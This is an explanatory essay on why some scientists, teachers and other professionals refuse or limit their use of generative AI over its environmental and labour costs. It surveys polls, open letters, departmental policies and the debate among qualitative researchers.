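# Refusing AI tools over their environmental and labour costs: the arguments among scientists and other professionals

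## Who refuses AI tools at work, and on what grounds

Some scientists, teachers, programmers and other professionals decline to use AI tools in their work. Their reasons include the electricity and water that data centres consume and the conditions of the people who label data for AI companies. Many of their colleagues know about these issues but use the tools anyway, some within limits they set themselves.

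The dispute is about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images on request, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company builds a model from data, which is called training, and then runs it to answer requests, which is called inference. Both take place in data centres, buildings full of computers that use electricity and need cooling, often with water. A prompt, which is one message typed by a user, may lead to one call to the model or many. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, keeps calling the model without new prompts. The amount of computing involved in "using AI" can therefore vary widely.

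Data annotation is labelling, ranking, correcting or filtering the material that companies use to train and test models. Data workers are the people who do this work or moderate content, often through a subcontractor or an online platform. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026), a paper on generative AI in qualitative research, draws on work by Miceli and colleagues to argue that data workers face psychologically disturbing content, low wages, wage theft, and employers who exploit people in vulnerable positions.

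### Refusal and other kinds of non-use

From here on, refusal means declining on principle to use generative AI in one's work. Many people who don't use it have other reasons. A biologist who writes twenty-line scripts may not need help, and another may have tried a chatbot, got broken code and gone back to the manual. Conditional use falls between refusal and ordinary use. It means using AI only under stated conditions, which may cover the purpose, the size of the model, the supplier or disclosure of its use.

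Some workers limit their use of AI out of personal preference or for practical reasons rather than on principle. Fortune (2026) quoted Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, who uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides because she took the time to learn how and sees no need for help. The same article covered a poll of US workers. Among those who had AI tools available but did not use them, about a quarter had used AI at work and found it unhelpful, and about two in ten felt unprepared to use it well.

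Surveys seldom separate people who refuse AI on ethical grounds from other non-users. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of the Italian public, sorts 373 non-users into 151 (40.5%) who did not know of chatbots or could not use them and 222 (59.5%) "deliberate non-users". The second group includes people who saw no use for a chatbot as well as people who preferred to do without one, so the number of ethical objectors among the 222 is unknown. Among researchers, unfamiliarity can be mistaken for disapproval. 190researchblog, in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, describes a survey in which women used AI for research less than men did. Differences in familiarity with the tools, rather than negative attitudes, explained most of that gap.

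People who refuse AI tools on principle usually give more than one reason. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) lists environmental costs and labour exploitation alongside data extraction, concentration of power and the normalisation of surveillance, and calls choosing not to use generative AI for these reasons "a valid position". The lab's own work consists largely of evaluating the technology. Other people's objections start from their research method. Bond University's *NATURE. Career Feature. Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI* (2026) records an interview with Tanisha Jowsey, who had taken a public position against AI in reflexive qualitative research, in which the investigator's own interpretation is part of the method. People who object on environmental and labour grounds also commonly cite copyright, inaccurate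 output and loss of skill.

The objections to AI tools are worth separating because different facts would answer each one. Clean electricity would remove much of the objection about carbon but would not affect the one about copyright. Higher pay for annotators would not address a teacher's fear that students will stop writing for themselves.

Professionals use the word "labour" for at least three complaints about AI, so a lecturer who refuses AI over labour may not be thinking of data workers. The word can mean the treatment of those workers. It can also mean the use of other people's writing and art. In *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2026), one of several open letters and pledges, from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), educators decline to endorse "the automation and exploitation of intellectual and creative labor". Finally, it can mean the professional's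 own job. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Britt Paris, who chairs the AAUP's technology committee, called AI both "a labor issue" and "an environmental issue". But her complaint that AI serves as a "tool of austerity" concerned universities that cut teaching assistants and support staff.

### How many professionals avoid AI

The journal *Nature* released a poll of 1,907 scientists in June 2026. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*, 34% said they never used AI for research, 15% used it monthly, 26% weekly and 25% daily. Almost 48% felt negative about AI, 30% positive and 22% neutral. While 63% thought the risks of AI tools that help analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, almost 60% expected to fall behind without AI tools.

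Even if all of the 34% of respondents who never use AI feel negative about it, about 14% of respondents feel negative about it and still use it. The poll is a poor guide to scientists in general because its 1,907 respondents chose to take part, and a poll about AI is likely to attract people with strong feelings about it. The 34% also includes people who don't use AI for reasons other than refusal.

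Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) reports on a larger survey from the same year, answered in March by 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies. Nearly half used AI frequently for gathering information and for editing. The other half are not all non-users, because someone who opens a chatbot twice a month might not count as a frequent user. The share of frequent users was around 48% among researchers with under three years' experience and around 34% among those with twenty years or more. In the *Nature* poll, 51% used AI at least weekly, so the two surveys roughly agree if "frequent" means something like weekly. Both relied on people who were willing to answer a questionnaire about AI, and Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, also develops AI tools for researchers.

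Other surveys found smaller shares of non-users. In the survey that 190researchblog describes, 22.2% of researchers never used AI for work and 25.9% used it daily or more. The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI in their research and about a fifth do not, but only 63 people replied. The risks they raised included environmental impact, fabricated references and loss of critical thinking. Across these surveys, between about a fifth and a third of the researchers who responded did not use AI at all.

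The true share may be lower if people understate their AI use. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports on an Oxford University Press survey in which nearly half of journal authors did not fully disclose their AI use. That finding concerns disclosure to journals, which might harm an author, and people have less reason to hide their use in an anonymous questionnaire.

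Outright rejection is much rarer than non-use. In *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?*, Stuhler, Stoltz, Alvero and Taylor (2026) asked sociologists about 19 research practices, and only 5% found all uses of generative AI unacceptable. Having AI generate the outline of an article was unacceptable to 40%, while 34% thought it acceptable even without disclosure. The 5% is probably the closest thing to a measure of categorical objection in any one discipline, but it measures what sociologists think is acceptable, not what they do. Someone can refuse to use AI without condemning every colleague who uses it.

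The AAUP's own report, published in December 2026, gives no such percentages. It is based on a qualitative survey of more than 200 faculty members the previous April. Whitford reports that some respondents used no AI, for moral and practical reasons, and that many of those who used it had taken it up grudgingly to cope with shrinking support. Reluctant users may well share the refusers' objections but lack the time to act on them.

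### What non-users give as their reasons

The most detailed evidence on motive comes from *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), which covers scientists who write code for their research. The researchers collected responses between 10 July and 25 August 2025 and kept 868 for analysis. They recruited through online groups for research programmers, newsletters, and a mailing to 18,851 University of Michigan employees with "research" in their job title. Respondents could enter a draw for one of five $100 prizes. Because anyone could pass the link on, the response rate can't be calculated.

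O'Brien and colleagues state that this is a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach. Of the 868 respondents, 843 were in the United States and 809 worked in higher education. The largest group, 331 people, were graduate students. Readers can learn a good deal about American campuses from the results, but little about industry or poorer countries.

About a quarter of the respondents did not regularly use generative AI for programming. The researchers asked those who had never tried the tools, or had tried them and given up, why, and 210 answered in their own words. Parker drew up a first list of themes, and O'Brien checked it against the same answers. The two then merged some themes and split others. "Not needed", for example, had combined the view that one's programming was too simple to need AI with the view that existing resources, such as the question-and-answer site Stack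 Overflow, were enough. O'Brien relabelled every answer with the revised list, and the two resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

These were the eight most frequent themes in the count by O'Brien and colleagues:

| Stated reason for not using AI to program | Answers | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to stay self-reliant and keep learning | 45 | 21.4% |
| Ethical concerns | 45 | 21.4% |
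| No demand for it in their work | 42 | 20.0% |
| No time saved, or time lost | 41 | 19.5% |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output | 40 | 19.0% |
| Existing tools are enough | 21 | 10.0% |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 | 9.0% |
| Privacy | 10 | 4.8% |

One answer could carry several labels, and the 210 answers received 302 in total, so the percentages in the table overlap and don't divide non-users into separate groups. Ethics ties for first place, but the five leading reasons are within five answers of one another, which is too close to rank in a sample like this. Complaints about accuracy and lost time, which were about the tools of mid-2025, will become outdated sooner than objections to a company's behaviour, which don't depend on how good its code is.

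Of the 45 ethical answers, 25 concerned the environment and 24 the practices of AI companies. Thirteen expressed mistrust of AI systems, five a fear that bad code would spread, five a sense that using AI was unprofessional, and two a worry about programmers' skills in general. These labels also overlap, since they add up to 74, and at least four people must have named both the environment and company practices. The "ethical" heading is loose, because the mistrust group includes a respondent who objected that machine learning "has serious limitations", which is a doubt about quality more than about ethics.

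The environment comes up in just over half of the ethical answers, about 12% of all the written answers, and the replies of about 3% of the 868 scientists surveyed. Not everyone in this small group refuses AI tools entirely. One, citing the environmental impact, wrote, "I will only use AI tools if I am desperate". Another judged that the environmental and social impacts were not worth "the small amount of time they would save me". Presumably the choice would have been harder if the tools had saved more time. The 3% also leaves out scientists who worry about the environment but program with AI anyway, because the researchers put this question only to non-users.

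Labour was not a separate category. An answer about underpaid annotators would most naturally have been counted among the 24 on company practices, which included the complaint that training AI "is basically theft". If so, at most 24 answers cited labour, and possibly none did.

Environmental and labour objections are even harder to find among professional programmers. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports the reasons of 38 respondents who did not use generative AI for software work. About 23% cited lack of skill or time, 21% had no need for it, 19% thought the tools weren't good enough, and 13% had security concerns. Copyright, loss of skill, and privacy and ethics (a single category) each accounted for less than 10%, or at most three people.

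Teachers bring up the environment more readily, at least in interviews. In those conducted for *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a small subset of teachers gave it as a reason for their reluctance to use AI. An elementary school teacher had "pulled back" after seeing something about how much water AI uses. A high school science teacher, who thought they might be the school's most vocal opponent of AI, had told colleagues about the water that cools the servers. The only other teacher quoted on this point mentioned the carbon footprint. Among these teachers, cutting back on AI was as typical as opposing it outright.

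How often people cite any of these grounds depends heavily on how the researcher asks. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked American adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons, none of which concerned the environment or data workers' conditions. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, 45% inaccurate information and 29% not knowing how to use the tools.

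Surveys that list the environment as a possible reason for refusing AI can overstate its importance. In *Taking no seriously*, Kaye (2026) asked about 100 US adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week why they hadn't. When they first answered in their own words, most said they had no use for one, and barely 7% mentioned the environment. A few screens later, the same people saw a checklist of 25 reasons. They ticked 6.2 on average, and environmental impact was the most common choice, at 62%. Kaye thinks citing the environment is partly a respectable way to express a broader distrust of AI companies. That may be right, but the survey comes from Inflection AI, an AI company, and its tiny sample was not one of professionals. About one in ten respondents also volunteered that they did use chatbots now and then. Another possible explanation is that people with no use for a chatbot don't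 need an environmental reason to avoid it, but can still sincerely object on those grounds when a list brings them to mind.

The scientists in the O'Brien survey were not given a checklist, so their 12% should be compared with Kaye's 7% rather than his 62%. It is a fair indication of how many non-users think of the environment first when asked why they don't use AI tools, but it probably underestimates how many would agree that the environment counts as a reason.

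## The case for refusing

Scientists who answer a survey explain their refusal in a line or two, but people who write open letters, articles and departmental policies against AI give fuller arguments because they have to persuade others. Some argue that AI saves too little time to justify the harm, or that nobody should take part in exploitation. Others appeal to solidarity with the people harmed, to the standards of their profession, or to the claim that AI's adoption is not inevitable. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and some of them would still hold if AI turned out to do little environmental harm.

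### Weighing the time saved against the harm

The argument from proportionality has two factual premises: using generative AI contributes to serious harm, and it saves the user only a little time or effort. The moral premise is that nobody should contribute to serious harm for a small convenience. The conclusion is that people should not use generative AI.

In *Why I Don’t Use AI*, an article in a magazine for programmers, Balaam (2025) gives four ethical reasons for avoiding large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots: their environmental impact, the exploitation of low-paid workers, biased and dangerously wrong results, and the unfair use of people's creative work. Under "other reasons", he cites a trial in which open-source developers were 19% less productive with AI tools, and a British study that found no productivity gain. These doubts about the benefit belong in the ethical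 case too, because even a moderate harm is hard to justify if the tool saves no time. But the developers in that trial used tools from early 2025, and the argument about productivity gets weaker as the tools improve.

Balaam is more worried about where the industry is heading than about the electricity one programmer's prompts use, which a colleague might say is very little. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects his company to spend trillions of dollars on data centres and who has written that more spending brings "continuous and predictable gains". Balaam argues that companies that believe this will never try to curb their energy use. If he is right, a user should weigh the time saved against a share of that expansion as well as the electricity behind one answer, though he doesn't estimate how big one user's share is.

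Some qualitative researchers see no benefit in generative AI, at least for their own kind of analysis. In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (*Qualitative Inquiry*, 2025), Jowsey, Braun and colleagues write on behalf of 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries. Glessmer's admiring blog post, *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, lists their three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs humans to do it, and AI does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content.

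The signatories concede that this last ground is an ethical objection rather than a methodological one, but they call the three "interconnected". They warn against ignoring the harm to others "especially in light of points 1 and 2" (the two points about method). The reasoning is presumably that a researcher who uses AI for work it can't do gets no benefit to set against the harm, so even a small harm is too much. The drawback of tying the grounds together is that a colleague who finds AI useful in this kind of analysis does see a benefit, so for them the ethical objection has to rest on how bad the harm is. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, for example, Greenhalgh shares the concerns about meaning-making and environmental harm but doesn't think they justify rejecting all use of AI.

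*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), a position paper from the month before, also concludes that the risks of using generative AI in qualitative research outweigh the benefits. It advises putting sound methodology ahead of novelty, so the risks it considers are largely risks to the research itself.

The proportionality argument depends more on measurement than the refusers' other arguments do. Its conclusion could be reversed if a prompt were found to use little electricity and water, or if a tool saved weeks instead of minutes.

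### Complicity in exploitation

Some people refuse to use AI tools because they want to avoid complicity, which is moral responsibility for taking part in, or benefiting from, a wrong that others commit. They argue that companies build AI products by exploiting people, and that no one should take part in exploitation or knowingly benefit from it. They conclude that professionals should not use these products, however much time the products save.

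Balaam cites press reports about workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour. He quotes a description of the material they had to read: "it seeps into your brain and you can’t get rid of it." The University of Surrey's *The AI Dilemma in Qualitative Research* quotes Katie Shilton, a professor of information studies at the University of Maryland, on students who use AI for class assignments. She says they benefit from the work of people whose writing and images trained the models, and of poorly paid contractors who flagged obscene and hateful content. She argues that anyone using the tools to make life easier should think about "whose lives they made harder".

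The philosophy department at the University of Edinburgh bans AI by default in students' assessed work. Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?* (2026) prints the ban with nine reasons for it, none of which mentions data workers. One reason is that companies trained many AI systems on texts without their authors' consent, so giving those systems prompts and documents "amounts to collusion in such piracy".

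Shilton's students benefit from work that other people have already done, whereas Edinburgh's would contribute to an ongoing wrong. The department's argument therefore depends on evidence that further use helps to sustain the practice. Shilton's instead depends on the principle that benefiting from a past wrong can itself be wrong, which philosophers dispute.

Teachers can also become complicit by recommending AI to others. A lecturer who sets an exercise in ChatGPT makes the whole class into customers, including any students who object. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (6 July 2025), the signatories put "exploitative labour" first in a list of AI's unacceptable harms. They promise not to promote products built on "unethically-developed foundation models" (large general-purpose models on which companies build other products), and name ChatGPT, Claude,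 Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Llama.

A person can be complicit in a small wrong. People who won't buy clothes from a sweatshop don't first ask how many workers it has. But the facts behind an objection must be true of the particular product, so the objection about data workers would not apply to a supplier that paid and protected its annotators.

The same reasoning can rule out more than refusers intend. Derek Baker observed in a comment on the Edinburgh policy that its objections to piracy and profit-driven corporations would also count against Microsoft's grammar checker, although the policy exempts ordinary spelling and grammar software. Patrick Lin replied that the department may have made the exemption just to avoid disrupting standard practice. That is a sensible way to write a rule for students, but it means the department tolerates some of what it calls collusion.

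### Solidarity with workers and communities

The argument from solidarity is that professionals should side with the people AI harms, and that refusing to use AI at work is one way to do so. Data workers and communities near data centres suffer harms that most users never see. They have little power over the companies responsible, and professionals have more influence.

GCDI's *Hidden Costs of AI and the Case for Luddite Thinking*, an essay from the City University of New York, concedes that personal consumption has little impact on global emissions. But its author sees a big difference between asking ChatGPT for "a silly picture for personal use" and accepting AI in the workplace. The essay's model for refusing AI at work is the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machinery after factory owners had used it to replace them in 1811.

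The author argues that employers use AI to replace or downgrade staff in rich countries while relying on worse-paid workers elsewhere, and that much of the damage from American carbon emissions also falls on other countries. The author therefore calls refusing AI at work "a stand for workers everywhere". This argument combines a labour complaint about data workers with one about professionals' own jobs. Solidarity is easier for professionals with both complaints because they have a personal interest in refusing, though that doesn't make it insincere.

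Environmental campaigners apply the same idea to data centres. In 2025 Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, called for a national moratorium on new ones. Over 230 organisations supported its letter to Congress, according to the group's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026), and its *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* describes a larger coalition. The letter to Congress blames the expansion of data centres for more fossil fuel pollution, strained water resources and higher electricity prices.

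On 30 November 2026, Food & Water Watch promised its supporters that it would not use generative AI in its content. *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You* (DiFelice, 2026) presents the promise alongside the campaign for a moratorium. Supporters might doubt a campaign against data centres if its organisers used those data centres to write their appeals, so the promise would make sense even if the group's own AI use would have been tiny.

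Solidarity usually means doing what the people you support have asked for. When strikers ask customers not to cross a picket line, the customers who stay away know they are helping in the way the strikers want. Neither Balaam nor the educators cite a data worker who wants users to stop using AI. Food & Water Watch's coalition asks Congress for a moratorium, which people could support while still using chatbots. Professionals can refuse AI to show whose side they are on without knowing whether refusing reduces the harm, but refusal is a poor way to support the workers if they would rather keep the work.

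### Keeping the choice open

Many refusers object to being told that AI is coming whatever they do. They argue that a technology spreads through many separate decisions by employers, universities and individuals, and that each person who goes along makes it harder for the next to decline. They see refusing as a way to keep the choice open for themselves and others.

Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, have made this case at greatest length. In June 2025 they and 29 colleagues addressed *Open Letter* (2025) to Dutch universities. It compares the AI industry to the tobacco and petroleum industries, which also sold harmful products for profit. In September, Guest, Suarez and colleagues followed with a paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, which rejects several assumptions they think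 the industry has encouraged, including that academics must embrace the future and that all students now cheat with AI or need it.

In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest explains the comparison with tobacco by saying that tobacco companies long pointed to university research they had subsidised as proof that their products were healthy. Van Rooij fears that AI companies' funding of AI research could distort scientific knowledge in a similar way. Cognitive Bleed's critical response, *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, quotes the paper's closing lines, which call for "choosing to individually quit smoking" and for "demanding regulation of the tobacco industry". By analogy, the paper supports both individual refusal of AI and regulation of the industry.

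The Edinburgh philosophers say much the same about their own institution, writing that corporations can take over language and thought only "if academics and students allow it". Critics in the comments objected that students taught without AI would be unprepared for a world full of it. One commenter, Jordan, answered that even a strict ban in philosophy courses would have very little effect on a student's overall use of AI. This is reassuring about students' prospects, but it also means that such a ban would do little to slow the spread of AI.

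Refusers have a stronger case when they make a local claim. Between two thirds and four fifths of the researchers in recent surveys already use AI, and a few thousand signatures are unlikely to reverse that. But a department can decide how it teaches, as Edinburgh did. The Dutch letter says that "reasoned resistance must always be an option", which doesn't require anyone to stop AI elsewhere. Even this modest request may fail. By July 2026, Guest reported, Radboud's executive board had gone a year without replying to the letter, though the letter went on to collect 1,919 verified signatures.

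The argument that AI is avoidable counters the objection that refusing it is futile, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse. People could equally keep open the option of working without spreadsheets, and that alone is no reason to give them up. The argument has to be combined with one of the others to establish that AI does harm, and the size of the harm matters only as much as it does to that other argument.

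### Professional standards

According to the argument from professional integrity, the codes that limit how researchers work should also cover the tools they use. Researchers already accept, for example, that they can't enrol patients in a trial without consent, even when that would be quicker. If choosing a tool is part of the work, the profession's standards apply to that choice, and professionals should not use AI products that breach them.

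Guest and her co-authors write that university values such as sustainability, openness and responsibility "should naturally constrain AI use in academia". Downes (2025) quotes and criticises this sentence because he thinks academics would do more for these values by defending them directly than by attacking AI.

The paper sets out its position as five principles. Honesty means disclosing any use of AI and making no unfounded claims about what it can do. Scrupulousness means using only products validated for the specific scientific purpose. Transparency requires open-source software whose results others can reproduce, and independence requires research free of AI companies' agendas. Responsibility means that the use of AI must not harm people, animals or the environment, or break copyright, privacy, labour or other laws.

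Only the principle of responsibility concerns environmental and labour costs. A closed commercial chatbot would breach the principle of transparency even if it ran entirely on solar power. An open model could still breach the principle of responsibility because of its environmental or labour costs. A literal ban on any environmental harm would also rule out flights to conferences and most large computations. A workable version needs a threshold, so a profession that adopts one has to know how large the harm is.

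Lupetti, Cavallin and Murray-Rust, who teach design, tried to measure the environmental impact of using AI in their own courses. Their field increasingly teaches sustainability, but they found no established method for calculating the impact of an AI exercise. *The Unbearable Lightness of Prompting* (2025) revisits a two-day workshop that one of them ran in 2023, with another's help, for 49 students. They applied a published estimate of the energy needed to generate one image to the images from the workshop.

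They found that such a workshop can easily double the energy used by students' computers, which works against universities' efforts to save energy. The comparison covers only the computers, so the doubled amount might still be small next to what a university uses for heating and lighting. But teachers can control this energy use. Lupetti and colleagues point out that although educators can't change the energy companies have already used to train a model, they add to the energy used for inference every time a class uses one.

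### How far refusal goes

The educators' letter is the most specific about what its signatories will and won't do. In its eight commitments, they promise:

1. not to use generative AI to mark student work, give feedback or design courses;
2. not to promote institutional products built on unethically developed models, or let corporate partnerships compromise academic freedom;
3. not to accept sales claims without evidence, or spread hype at students' expense;
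4. not to train students to replace their own intellectual effort with AI;
5. not to ask students or staff to go against academic integrity by promoting unethical products;
6. not to rewrite the curriculum to add generative AI in the name of "AI literacy";
7. not to force other educators to comply with technology they find unethical;
8. to honour students' right to refuse as well.

The educators' letter had 1,061 verified signatures on 29 November 2025, and a later copy of the letter shows 1,302.

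In *The Right to Resist*, Furze defends the signatories, although he uses AI, teaches others to use it and did not sign. He stresses that they claim a personal right and don't ask to ban colleagues or students from using AI. That is broadly accurate, but a teacher's choice rarely affects only the teacher. A signatory's students get no AI feedback or AI literacy lessons from that teacher, whether or not they share the teacher's objections.

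Other refusers set different limits. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, disputes the case made by qualitative researchers who call AI "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis. Their position rules out AI entirely for one method but leaves open whether a signatory may use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. Balaam avoids AI "where I can", which allows for work that makes it hard to avoid.

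| Statement | What it rules out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Educators' letter | Marking, feedback and course design with AI; promoting products built on large commercial models | The signatories |
| Jowsey and colleagues | AI in reflexive qualitative analysis | The signatories, who invite readers to consider their own position |
| Dutch open letter | AI for student assignments; new AI features in university software | Students and staff, if universities agree |
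| Edinburgh policy | AI in assessed philosophy work | Students, unless a course organiser or an approved learning adjustment allows it |
| Balaam | Large language models, where he can avoid them | Himself |
| Food & Water Watch's pledge | Generative AI in its content | The organisation |

A rule for other people needs more justification than a personal refusal. A lecturer who feels complicit in the exploitation of data workers has a reason to stop using AI, but students may weigh that exploitation differently. Edinburgh's first five reasons accordingly concern learning, honesty and the quality of the work, and the environment comes eighth. Those first five could justify a ban on AI in essays regardless of how AI affects the environment or workers.

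Refusers also disagree about which systems they are refusing. Guest and van Rooij work in the academic field of AI, and the Dutch letter objects to companies calling their products AI. The paper's principles would allow an open and validated tool that harmed nobody. The educators' position is less clear. They object to generative AI "in its current form" and single out products built on unethically developed models, which seems to leave room for better ones. But they also promise not to mark work or design courses with AI, without making an exception for a small model running on a teacher's own laptop.

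Teachers who object to AI's environmental costs seldom follow a written policy. *Relief or displacement?* draws on spring 2025 interviews with 22 teachers in a large American school district. The district had encouraged teachers to use a platform, MagicSchool AI, but had no formal policy on AI in the classroom, so teachers set their own limits. Overall, the study found that they were negotiating what AI should and shouldn't do in their work rather than simply adopting or resisting it. The teacher who "pulled back" after learning about water use fits this pattern. Strict refusers may be missing from the sample, however, because the district's director of educational technology sent the invitations, and most participants had tried several AI tools.

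Lupetti and colleagues want to leave design educators a similar freedom. They offer five alternative stances on AI, each with actions to reduce its environmental impact, and ask teachers to choose according to their situation and beliefs. They write that educators now decide mainly on "gut feelings and personal beliefs" because nobody has given them the figures. Better figures would help a teacher weighing an exercise against the electricity it uses, but would matter much less to one who refuses because of how companies treat data workers.

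## The case for using AI despite its costs

Conditional users accept much of what refusers say about the harms of AI, but conclude that they should limit and disclose their own use and that AI companies should be regulated. Full adopters think the benefits outweigh the costs, or that a professional who abstains lets down patients, students or the public.

### Accepting the harms and still using AI

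Conditional users of AI can point out that some uses are worth far more than others. A sociologist who has a model sort five thousand survey answers and a colleague who has it draw a cartoon for a slide both add to the demand for data centres, but the sociologist is more likely to get something worthwhile. If the harm grows with the amount of computing, people can prevent some of it by dropping the trivial uses. This reasoning applies the refusers' own proportionality argument to each use instead of to AI as a whole.

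The argument for using AI only for important tasks works less well against objections about labour. Someone who thinks it wrong to benefit from underpaid annotation will still object when the task is important. People who defend such use have to reply that the company is responsible for the wrong, not the user, or that users can help to put it right by choosing suppliers or pressing for regulation.

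Full adopters can point to what AI has already done for science. In *Considerations on the environmental impact of AI in science*, a paper for the International Science Council, Albornoz and Norori (2025) cite an estimate that training a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, can have a carbon footprint of over 100 tonnes. Powering 20 American homes for a year has about the same footprint. They present this as a large environmental impact, but a full adopter could consider it worthwhile, given what biologists can do with the predictions. However, AlphaFold is a different kind of tool from a chatbot, so its success doesn't justify using ChatGPT to write a department's emails.

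The argument from duty is harder for refusers to dismiss. Professionals have obligations to particular people, and refusing AI may harm those people. For example, a tired doctor may miss a drug interaction that an AI system would have caught. Goh makes a similar argument about research. He describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, which its authors estimated would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year without AI. He argues that few teams can afford that, especially at underfunded institutions and in the Global South, so "vast amounts of lived experience" from patients, workers and migrants go unexamined. Goh has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he runs a company that provides an AI platform for qualitative research.

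The duty to use AI exists only where AI does the job well and no less harmful method would work. Even then, it might not outrank other duties. A charity has a duty to the people it feeds, but it must not underpay its cleaners to feed more of them. Someone who refuses to use AI could argue that a university, likewise, must not rely on underpaid data labellers to do more good.

### Replies to the qualitative researchers

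A letter by Jowsey and colleagues rejecting generative AI for reflexive qualitative research drew at least six replies between December 2025 and June 2026. Most of them focus on the letter's claims about method rather than its ethical argument that generative AI harms the environment and workers.

De Paoli (2025) gives the most detailed reply on method in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*. He repeated part of an experiment in which Jowsey and a different group of co-authors had tested Microsoft's Copilot on five sets of data, uploading each set whole with one long prompt that asked for a complete thematic analysis. In one set, interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder, Copilot had found no themes for the 21 practitioners and had made up seven of the eight quotations it supplied.

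De Paoli gave the same interviews to another model, GPT-4o, one at a time, and split the analysis into steps. He obtained 273 codes (short labels for ideas in the text), each with a quotation. He looked up 21 of the quotations and found all of them in the data, although the model had left words out of four. He doesn't think the result was better than the original human analysis. He argues that critics haven't shown that a person working with a model can't produce something "good enough".

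De Paoli then answers nine objections, most of them adapted from Alan Turing's 1950 essay on whether machines can think. They include the objections that a model has no consciousness and that it invents things, but none concerns the environment or labour. His procedure may strengthen the environmental objection, since he got a more reliable analysis partly by using the model many more times. Copilot received one prompt for a whole set of data, whereas De Paoli's method sends the model a separate request for each interview and further requests to compare the codes and group them into themes.

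Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, also argue mainly about method. They fear that rejecting the technology entirely would cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere, and they want researchers to use it critically and keep control of the analysis. In their abstract they call for "ethical responsibility" but mention neither the environment nor data workers. They compare generative AI to earlier software for qualitative analysis, which some researchers also distrusted. The comparison may ease worries about method, but a program that stores and sorts codes on a researcher's own computer doesn't need a giant data centre or annotators. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* points out that Friese also has a commercial interest, since she represents a start-up in this field.

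The February 2026 position paper *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* opposes the "categorical rejection" of generative AI in qualitative analysis. This argument doesn't by itself answer the environmental or labour objection, because someone can think a total ban goes too far and still find most uses too harmful.

Goh accepts the ethical objections more fully than any of these writers. He writes that data centres consume "staggering amounts of energy" and that workers in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere often endure "brutal conditions for poverty wages". He says responsible researchers must grapple with this. But he sets the matter aside because he thinks the letter ultimately rests on its claim about meaning. Qualitative researchers had to fight for recognition from colleagues who trusted only what they could count, and slow, close reading became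 part of their identity. In his view, the signatories are defending that identity, and they react defensively to AI because it resembles the old threat.

Goh offers no evidence about the signatories' motives, as one reader complained beneath the article. Even if he is right about their motives, people can reach a sound conclusion for reasons of identity, and those motives don't affect what annotators are paid. He concedes that the environmental and labour objections are serious but doesn't answer them.

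Greenhalgh, writing in March 2026, shares the environmental concern but would manage the risk through governance instead of rejecting all use of AI. She also distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led analysis assisted by AI. Her reasoning is strong for environmental harm, because that harm is a matter of degree. Someone who argues that nobody should use AI because it emits carbon has to argue that every use does more harm than good, which is implausible for a small job with a large benefit. Her abstract doesn't mention labour, and the same reasoning wouldn't settle the labour objection, since people who object to complicity in exploitation don't usually think a small amount of it is acceptable.

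In their June 2026 paper *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, the sociologists Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object that generative AI is not a single method. The term covers many models, including open ones that researchers can download, adjust and run on their own computers. They "might tend to agree" that qualitative researchers should not use ChatGPT, but they think a ban on the whole category is indefensible. They answer the environmental objection briefly, by pointing to smaller models designed to use less energy. On labour, they discuss consent for the use of training data but not the treatment of the people who label it. They also consider it legitimate for a researcher not to use generative AI at all.

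Taken together, the replies offer two remedies for environmental harm, governance and smaller models, and none for the treatment of data workers.

### Responsibility and governance

The argument for governance is that no individual researcher can fix the AI industry, so individual researchers should not be responsible for fixing it. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, which addresses people who study software development, takes this argument from Wheeler's *Technological reflexivity in practice* (2026). Wheeler, a sociologist at the University of Essex who studies sustainable consumption, had used ChatGPT and the AI features of two analysis programs, MAXQDA and NVivo, on more than 5,000 short answers in which young people imagined the life of someone their own age in 2050. Many of the answers expressed fear or anger about the climate.

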